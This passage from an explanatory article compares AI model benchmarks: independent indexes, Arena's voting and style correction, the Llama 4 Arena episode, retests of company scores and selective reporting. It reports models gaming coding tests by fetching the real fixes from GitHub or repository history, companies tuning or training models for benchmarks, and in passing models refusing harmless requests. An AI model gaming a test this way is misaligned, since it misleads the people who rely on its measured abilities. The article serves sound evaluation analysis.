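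Vals AI used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. Mistral's Large 4 scored 48.05% on the Vals index, behind the best models of seven Chinese companies, although the closest, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, was only 0.2 points ahead. Large 4 was also far behind the closed models that Mistral's 2025 launch left out, with Argon almost 21 points ahead.

Large 4 also shows how easily someone can misread an index without its version number. It scored 38 on the older version, on which DeepSeek was ahead. Less than three weeks after Downing's article, the best DeepSeek model with released weights had a score of 32 on version 5, so comparing the two scores without their versions would make Mistral appear to lead.

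In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the old version of Artificial Analysis's index in fourth place, three points behind the leader. Moonshot had promised to release the weights, so the model seemed about to close most of the gap between open and closed models. Days later, Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 of the index, on which Kimi scored 46 points, 12 behind Opus 5.5. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi had dropped to ninth.

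Pearl's main explanation is the move to private tests, which are meant to stop companies from preparing their models for known questions. He also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believed Chinese models were weaker in mathematics and science. Hsu had been talking to many Chinese labs and said they hadn't prioritized those subjects.

The published results make it possible to check these explanations against each other. Four benchmarks account for nearly all of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5:

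| Benchmark | Private | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the index gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59 | 34 | 3.75 points |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68 | 37 | 3.10 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46 | 28 or less | at least 2.70 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61 | 45 | 1.60 points |

Kimi lost almost 7 points on two public benchmarks, so private questions can't be the whole explanation. Three of the four benchmarks test science or academic knowledge, which fits Hsu's account. However, Kimi scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding test, but at least 18 points below Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, a private one. Preparing for known tests would produce that pattern, though the two benchmarks also measure different skills. Weakness in science probably explains more of the drop, but these scores can't show whether Moonshot trained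 on any test questions.

According to Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, or 8 ECI points on average. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the real gap larger.

A day after the switch to the new version, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis had not included the model in its launch ranking, and it entered in first place with a score of 59. Pearl noted that Google mentioned the result in the second sentence of its announcement. A company in first place can cite an outside index instead of publishing its own comparison table, so it doesn't have to test rival models itself.

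### Why the rankings disagree

These are the results for four pairs of late-2026 models that more than one evaluator has tested, with the higher score in bold:

| Pair | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | Vals AI | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra / Claude Fable 5.1 | 61 / **66** | **166** / 164 | 63.1 / **65.8** | – |
| GPT-6 Astra / Gemini 4 Argon | **57** / 50 | – | 63.1 / **68.9** | – |
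| Gemini 4 Carbon / Claude Opus 5.5 | **60** / 59 | – | – | 10.9 / **12** |
| GPT-6.2 Astra / Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 / **65** | top two | – | **19.3** / 16.4 |

The first Artificial Analysis result is from early September, before the index changed, and the others are from version 5 of the index. In every pair, at least two evaluators disagree about which model is better.

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by one point on the Intelligence Index, and Opus 5.5 leads Carbon by the equivalent of about two tasks on GDPx, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better. The margins between Astra and Argon are larger, 7 points in one direction and almost 6 in the other, and need a different explanation.

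Argon seems to be especially good at office work. It came first on Vals AI's test of financial analysis and on AutomationBench, where it completed 78% of the tasks. But AutomationBench makes up only 5% of the Intelligence Index, while science makes up 25%, and Astra was the best model on both science benchmarks. An evaluator that focuses mainly on business tasks will rank Argon higher.

The weights within an index can decide which model comes first. Using Artificial Analysis's weights, GPT-6 Astra averages 66.6 on the two science benchmarks and Opus 5.5 averages 59.8, if Astra's best physics result is counted. Opus 5.5 leads the full index by a point, but if science made up half of the index and the other categories shrank in proportion, Astra would lead by about 1.6 points.

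Epoch AI uses a statistical model, rather than weights set by hand, to give more influence to benchmarks that separate the models well, and the result depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Astra's narrow lead over Fable 5.1 by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. The Intelligence Index has no benchmark devoted to mathematics, which may partly explain why Fable led on that index.

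Evaluators also treat safety filters differently. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with its fallback model available, while GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. A model with strict filters will tend to do better under the first rule, even if the tests are otherwise identical.

Evaluators agree on how most models rank. Epoch AI measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree when ranking models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.68 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about three times out of four. Leading models have much closer scores, so benchmarks should disagree about their order more often.

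The evaluators agree more about what each model is good at than about which is best overall. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on its Intelligence Index but nothing on its index for coding agents, while GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index and lost 3 on the coding index. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but also thought it was bad at software engineering, a weakness Epoch AI had already found in the previous Astra. A programmer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 would therefore have learned more from the coding results than from any overall ranking.

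## How do public votes and community tests rank models?

On Arena, the public leaderboard formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, users submit their own tasks and vote on the answers, whereas Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Vals AI choose which tasks to test. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

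Arena can supply a missing comparison quickly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), GPT-5 joined three of its leaderboards on August 7, 2025, the same day OpenAI published its 29-row table with no rival models. Votes take time to collect, so people had presumably been voting on GPT-5 under a codename before the launch. This early testing helps buyers, but it also causes most of the complaints about Arena.

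### From a vote to a rating

A user types any prompt, and Arena shows answers from two models side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The user can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation shouldn't influence it.

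To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, ξ, and predicts how often A will beat B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA)).

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's rating more than a win over a weak one. The method also predicts results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so A should win about 69% of votes against C.

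Arena shows the strengths on an Elo-style scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With ratings R on that scale, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400)).

For a 50-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is 57%. The lower-rated model still wins 43% of the votes that aren't ties:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
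|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes. If its opponents are about equally strong and already have reliable ratings, the standard error of its rating is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 3.5 after 10,000. A new model's 10-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each position, which gives the best and worst rank that the models' confidence intervals allow. News stories about a new number one tend to leave out the spread.

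Arena also filters the votes. In July 2025, it was discarding about 10% as repeats of very common prompts and under 4% because the user had tried to make a model reveal its identity. Two months later, it started removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles. Users in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

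### What a vote measures

A vote records which answer one person preferred. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes, but a person who asks a question because they don't know the answer may not notice a mistake. In a separate experiment, *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

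To separate style from content, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. For length, the new version is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξA − ξB + γz))),

where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is how much voters reward length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a z of only 0.02 in size, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. If voters prefer longer answers whichever model wrote them, γ absorbs that advantage and the models' strengths no longer include it. The researchers treated headings, bold text and lists in the same way, though length mattered most.

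After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

Li and colleagues warn that Arena's correction for length can take away credit a model has earned, because an answer may be long for a good reason, such as explaining its reasoning. Arena can't tell from votes alone whether voters liked an answer for its length or for its content, since nobody randomly assigned the lengths.

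The kind of prompt also affects the rankings. Arena's users have included many developers, and one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla and OpenAI, became suspicious when a Gemini model led Arena by a wide margin but did worse in his own use. He had found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower. That is one person's experience, but it fits Claude's rise after the style correction.

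Votes on single answers are also a limited measure of how models handle long tasks, so Arena launched a leaderboard for agents in June 2026 that also uses signs such as corrections, retries and file downloads. These measures can mislead too. Until September 30, the leaderboard's "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it, so a model had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes and earned no credit if it got everything right the first time. Arena has since changed the score to cover every turn it can judge.

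### Llama 4's two versions

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, and heavily promoted the second-place ranking of one of them, Maverick, on Arena. But the version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the Maverick that people could download. Testers soon reported that the model performed quite differently elsewhere. Meta acknowledged that it had used an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

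Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When Arena corrected for style, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so the correction removed only part of its advantage. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

The released model was probably better than 32nd place suggests. The Decoder noted that many of the score differences were marginal and that an older Qwen model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick was ahead of that same Claude model on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. Still, promoting one version with the other's score was misleading, because the two ranked 30 places apart.

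heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena didn't expressly forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta left out that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to change its rules.

Meta also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this. He blamed the uneven results on services that hadn't yet set the model up properly. That could explain some poor results elsewhere, but Meta had still submitted a different model to Arena.

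When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account suggests that the problem went beyond one confusing label on Arena. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

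### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favored a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, while others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They combined several datasets covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

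To find models that companies were testing in secret, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The counts are approximate because the models' answers can be wrong. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta leading up to Llama 4's release, plus another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A company could see each variant's score and publish only the best one.

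It is less clear how much this helps. According to the paper's summary, testing 10 variants added about 100 points in a simulation, but according to its main text, testing 20 added about 50. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. They also tried it on Arena itself, where two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

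The gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce, given their margins of error, which is why choosing the higher score is unfair to a company that submits only one model. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

Private variants also give companies more data, because users send prompts to each one. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, exceeded 3.3%.

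Such data could help a company prepare, because users often repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To test the effect, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena data. They then compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

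| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but scores on the academic questions in MMLU didn't improve. The model had evidently become better at the kind of prompt people enter on Arena without gaining academic knowledge.

The last complaint was about removals. Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. Removals affected 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones. If users' prompts change after a model leaves, its old results can distort other models' ratings too. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% on another. When D left before the second type became common, B's rating still relied on its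 early wins over D, so B ranked higher than it should have.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena disputed most of this. It objected to a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because the smaller one covered only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in the published paper brings the total to 38.6%.

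Arena said the simulation of private testing used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to its real data. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes, which few users would notice, but it could change the order of models near the top. Arena also replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, which is true but doesn't address the complaint about choosing the luckier score.

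Arena also argued that helping a company find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. This is a fair defense if the variant voters prefer is also the most useful one. Llama 4 is a counterexample, since Meta tuned one version for voters and released a different one.

Arena denied favoring large labs. It said any company could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, which the older text had apparently left unclear. Arena acknowledged showing the best models more often and said it did so to give users a better experience.

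Finally, Arena pointed out that the 112% gain came from ArenaHard, where an AI model is the judge instead of human voters. This is a good reason not to quote the figure as a gain on Arena. But ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's, so the experiment is still some evidence that the data helps.

Arena has changed several rules since then:

- In July 2025, it improved its method of giving more weight to battles involving models that appear less often, which reduces the effect of unequal sampling on the ratings.
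- In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that had been in anonymous testing before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the public version.
- It keeps a public list of the models it has retired.
- If a company wants a score before the general release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

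Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, wouldn't let Meta keep an experimental Maverick on the leaderboard while releasing a different version. But it still lets companies test multiple variants and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a limit, such as three variants at a time. Arena has done neither, so readers still can't tell how many attempts a company needed.

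### Pelicans, puzzles and private questions

Some comparisons appear within hours of a launch because one person can run them. The best known is by Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, who asks each new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes a picture as shapes and coordinates, so the model has to work out in text where the wheels, pedals and legs should go. Willison explains in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles* that he had counted 30 significant releases in six months and found benchmark scores and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying.

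The test is cheap, and anyone can see whether the bicycle has a proper frame. In October 2026, a drawing by GPT-6.1 Terra at its highest reasoning effort cost 11 cents and took about four minutes. Willison typically posts one drawing for each effort level, which gives readers an idea of how extra computation affects the result.

But drawing is a very narrow skill, and a model may produce one good picture by luck. In *Qwen3.6‑35B‑A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, Willison (2026) preferred the pelican drawn by a 21-gigabyte model on his MacBook to the one drawn by Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's new flagship. A buyer would be unwise to choose the smaller model for serious work on that basis, and Willison calls the benchmark "deeply unscientific".

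The pelican test is now so famous that people suspect companies of training for it. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) argues that a company that did this would get caught, because Willison would ask its model to draw other animals on other vehicles. The post also quotes a denial from an OpenAI employee.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, did that check much more thoroughly. He had seven models draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, making 1,008 pictures, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations, although pelicans and bicycles may simply be hard to draw.

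Castillo therefore adjusted for the difficulty of each combination and looked for models that did unusually well on pelicans, bicycles or both. Only one of 21 results, Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, passed the usual threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about one. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but this need not be suspicious, since people usually show bicycles from the right side, where the chain is.

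Blatant cheating is unlikely given his results, but his study could have missed a boost smaller than about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. It also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model to draw better in general. In his posts under the tag *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026), Willison writes that Google is the only lab where he knows staff have worked specifically on SVG. Such training helps users, but it makes the pelican test a poorer guide to the model's other abilities.

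Extended NYT Connections, a benchmark by the developer Lech Mazur, uses *New York Times* puzzles in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups, each with a hidden link. Mazur adds words that belong to no group, so a model can't find the last group by elimination. The benchmark has hundreds of puzzles with objective answers, so it is much less subjective than judging a drawing of a pelican. It mainly tests associations between English words, though, and solutions to old puzzles are easy to find online. New puzzles make memorized answers less useful, but a company could still train its model on similar ones.

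Hobbyists can also find weaknesses that a launch post doesn't mention. Meta advertised that Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, could handle 10 million tokens of text. The fiction site Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a complicated story, including what each character knew. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of questions correctly, the larger Llama 4 model, Maverick, 28.1%, and Scout 15.6%. Gaps that large are informative even when the test is fairly small.

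A test needs more questions to detect smaller gaps between models. Prinzbench has 33 private questions and one grader. For scores near 50%, the standard error is almost 9 points, so two models would need to be about 24 points apart to be clearly different. Keeping the questions private protects them only partly, because testing a closed model means sending them to its maker's servers. Outsiders also can't check the grading because the questions are private. The grader's taste affects every score, so the results may be very useful to someone who does the same kind of work.

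### What people report on forums

On Hacker News and r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, users compare new models on work they know well. They can report problems that benchmarks rarely cover, such as refusals of harmless requests or slow performance on an ordinary graphics card. But people choose whether to post, often after a single attempt, and other users' votes decide which reports are easy to see. Early complaints about an open-weight model may also result from a faulty installation, as Al-Dahle said of Llama 4.

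Companies take part in these discussions too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, its announcement emphasized visual reasoning and computer use. On Hacker News, OpenAI's Ted Sanders wrote that Terra was probably better than Astra and Sol at technical communication, similar on vision and computer use, and "a bit worse on most other things". His comparison was more candid than most launch posts, but it covered only OpenAI's own models.

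## Do companies' own scores hold up when outsiders test them?

A launch table can mislead if a score is too high, or if every score is correct but the company included only the tests that suited its model. Repeating the published tests can reveal an inflated score, but it can't show whether the company left out tests on which its model did worse.

### The same science questions, asked twice

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from Epoch AI, which compared published scores on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with results from its own runs. It took one model from each of eight companies, choosing the best one it had tested itself. A positive gap means that the published score was higher:

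| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

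Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

None of the gaps is statistically significant. Even the largest gap relative to its standard error would occur by chance about a third of the time. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, and it found no evidence that companies had used majority voting to raise their scores. Even Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick, the model behind the company's trouble on Arena, was only one standard error above the retest score.

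These results rule out gross exaggeration, since an extra 10 points would very probably have shown up for any of the eight models. They are much weaker evidence against small inflation. A gap between the company's score and the outside score has to exceed 3.9 points to be significant for Grok 4, and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1. With a typical standard error of 2.6 points, the comparison would detect an inflation of 3 points about one time in five. In many rows of launch tables, the models differ by less than that. On GPQA Diamond itself, OpenAI reported a lead of 0.7 points for GPT-6 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash.

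Combining the models gives a more precise test. Without Mistral, the seven published scores exceed Epoch AI's by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 (the square root of the summed squared standard errors, divided by seven, or √51.2/7). The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the data are consistent with both accurate reporting and an average inflation of 3 points. Six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but seven tosses of a fair coin would be at least that lopsided, in either direction, one time in eight.

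The calculation leaves out random error in the companies' own scores, which makes the result look more certain than it is. It also includes luck in the choice of questions, which makes the result look less certain than it is if both sides use the same 198 questions, because most of that luck then cancels out. A gap of about a point could well be real without any dishonesty, because a company that knows its model's best settings could easily gain that much.

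### Retesting models that work with tools

GPQA Diamond is easy to repeat because the model only has to read a question and pick an answer. On an agentic benchmark, an outsider may get a lower score because of a worse harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 the institute overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits for this benchmark, retested important models and got significantly better results. Part of the gap between companies' scores and the older figures therefore came from Epoch AI's own software, though readers might have suspected the companies of exaggerating.

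Leaving out problems that won't run, as OpenAI did with 23 of the 500 for GPT-5, seems to matter much less. Epoch AI leaves out 16, and it calculated that excluding them from the benchmark's own leaderboard would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Differences between harnesses can be far larger. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites differences of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between standardized and custom harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which one model's score varied by nearly 48 points. But most of these comparisons use one run per harness, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from luck.

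In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and six Chinese models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to separate the harness's effect from chance variation. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13%, the same share as repeating the run. Switching models changed 26%.

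Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did little better in the company's own harness, Claude Code, than in the other two harnesses. On the hardest problems, it scored no higher in Claude Code. On 391 of the other problems, it scored about 2 points higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons.

They also found exceptions that could mislead even a careful outside evaluator. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't let a model continue an answer that has hit the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems. An evaluator who ran every model in OpenCode to be fair would have understated Qwen's ability and possibly overstated DeepSeek's.

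A single retest can also be misleading. In the first run on the larger problem set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When Liu and Han combined the runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, on average across many agentic benchmarks, the range of scores due to the model was 5.2 times the range due to the harness. But the harness's effect varies widely between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across harnesses, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing.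 The web browsing estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58, but even at 0.58 the choice of harness could often determine which model comes first.

An outsider's score a few points below the company's on an agentic benchmark is poor evidence that the company exaggerated. Matching scores don't prove that the result is sound either, because a retest can repeat the same mistake. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench. A developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment contained each project's full history, including later fixes, and that the model had looked up the solutions. Anyone who reran the test in that environment would probably have confirmed the score. Liu and Han found a similar problem when they gave models web access. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub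 in 71% of those trials, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

Blocking internet access during a test doesn't help if the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated in this way and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. An outsider could reproduce a contaminated score exactly, but it would still overstate how well the model fixes new bugs.

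### How seldom anyone checks

Most scores have no second measurement to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations.

When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores were more than 5% apart in 94 of 181 cases, or 52%. Some of these gaps may come from random error, which the 5% threshold ignores, or from different test settings. The count also doesn't show whether the company or the outsider had the higher score, so it can't be used to measure how often companies inflate their results. Only 7.2% of all combinations that more than one party had reported crossed the threshold, so the result also depends heavily on how the researchers grouped the data.

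Outsiders may struggle to find out why scores differ. For 180 combinations with results from both the company and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the companies' contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in footnotes or system cards that the researchers' automated collection didn't capture, but a reader would have to hunt for them.

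Agentic benchmarks, where the harness matters most, had the worst records, with no information on limits such as time or budget. They also had the largest share of scores that only the model's maker had reported, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

Technical reports on open-weight models follow a similar pattern, although anyone can download and test those models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 such reports. Eight included a third-party evaluation, and eight included results from rerunning the rival models under one setup. In 22 reports, at least some of the comparison scores were copied from other reports.

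### How large a lead selection can create

Suppose that two models are equally good overall and a company runs both on 20 benchmarks. Their scores on any one benchmark still differ, partly through luck and partly because each model has its own strengths. Let these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over all 20 benchmarks the expected lead is zero, but the company can create one by printing only the rows in which its model did best:

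| Rows printed, out of 20 | Expected average lead |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0 points |
| 15 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 6 | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 5.6 points |

The six highest of 20 values from a bell curve average 1.11 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average lead on the six chosen benchmarks would be 3.3 points. The company would rarely have too few favorable rows, because its model would win at least six of the 20 benchmarks 98% of the time. A reader who took the six rows for a fair sample would also find the lead convincing, because it is 2.7 times its apparent standard error of 3/√6, or 1.2 points.

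The rival could publish its own best six rows and show an equally large lead for itself. Even a model that was 3 points worse on average would lead by 0.3 points on its best six.

Retesting would reveal only part of this problem. If the 3.3-point lead came from luck in the company's runs, it would disappear when someone repeated the six tests. If it came from the model's real strengths, an outsider would confirm every number, but readers would still have the wrong impression of which model is better overall.

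A standard deviation of 3 points is a modest assumption. In the 17 rows of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tables that have scores for both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the differences between the two models have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With that much variation, publishing only the best six of 20 rows for one of two equal models would give it an apparent lead of about 6 points. Astra leads by 4.8 points on average, but the tables aren't a clean example of such selection because OpenAI also included rows where Astra lost.

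### Do models do better on the tests companies publicize?

If companies publicize the benchmarks that flatter their models, or train their models for the benchmarks they publicize, those models should look stronger on publicized benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues checked this with the method behind Epoch AI's capability index.

The researchers counted a benchmark as publicized if any of eight big developers had reported a score on it. Benchmarks that no developer had reported tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks created since 2024, nine publicized and ten not. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. To keep the two estimates on one scale, they placed one benchmark in both groups as a reference, and they repeated the calculation with different references.

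On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicized benchmarks. That equals two to three months of progress for frontier models, which were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers then split the benchmarks into random groups, 100 times for each reference, to see how often chance would produce a gap that large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

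This is decent evidence against a large effect, but 0.12 units is still roughly 3 points on Epoch AI's published index, more than the 2 points by which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1. The test also had too few benchmarks to detect a small effect. Judging by the p-values, only a gap of at least 0.2 units, or about four months of progress, would have been statistically significant.

The test could have missed the kind of selection in the worked example entirely, because Ho and colleagues classified benchmarks rather than launches. GPQA Diamond counts as publicized even for a company that left it out of an announcement because its model did badly. A company could therefore omit its worst results at every launch without changing how any benchmark was classified. Many of the scores also came from Epoch AI's own runs and other outside sources, so the test is better suited to detecting whether companies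 train for well-known benchmarks than whether they report their results selectively.

The method is also limited because it can mainly detect preparation that helped some models more than others. If every company prepared equally well for a benchmark, all the scores on it would rise together, and the method would rate the benchmark as easy rather than the models as overrated.

### GPT-6 Astra: five benchmarks revised after publication

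OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. Forlini compared archived copies and found changes on five benchmarks. OpenAI changed some of them again in a later version of the post:

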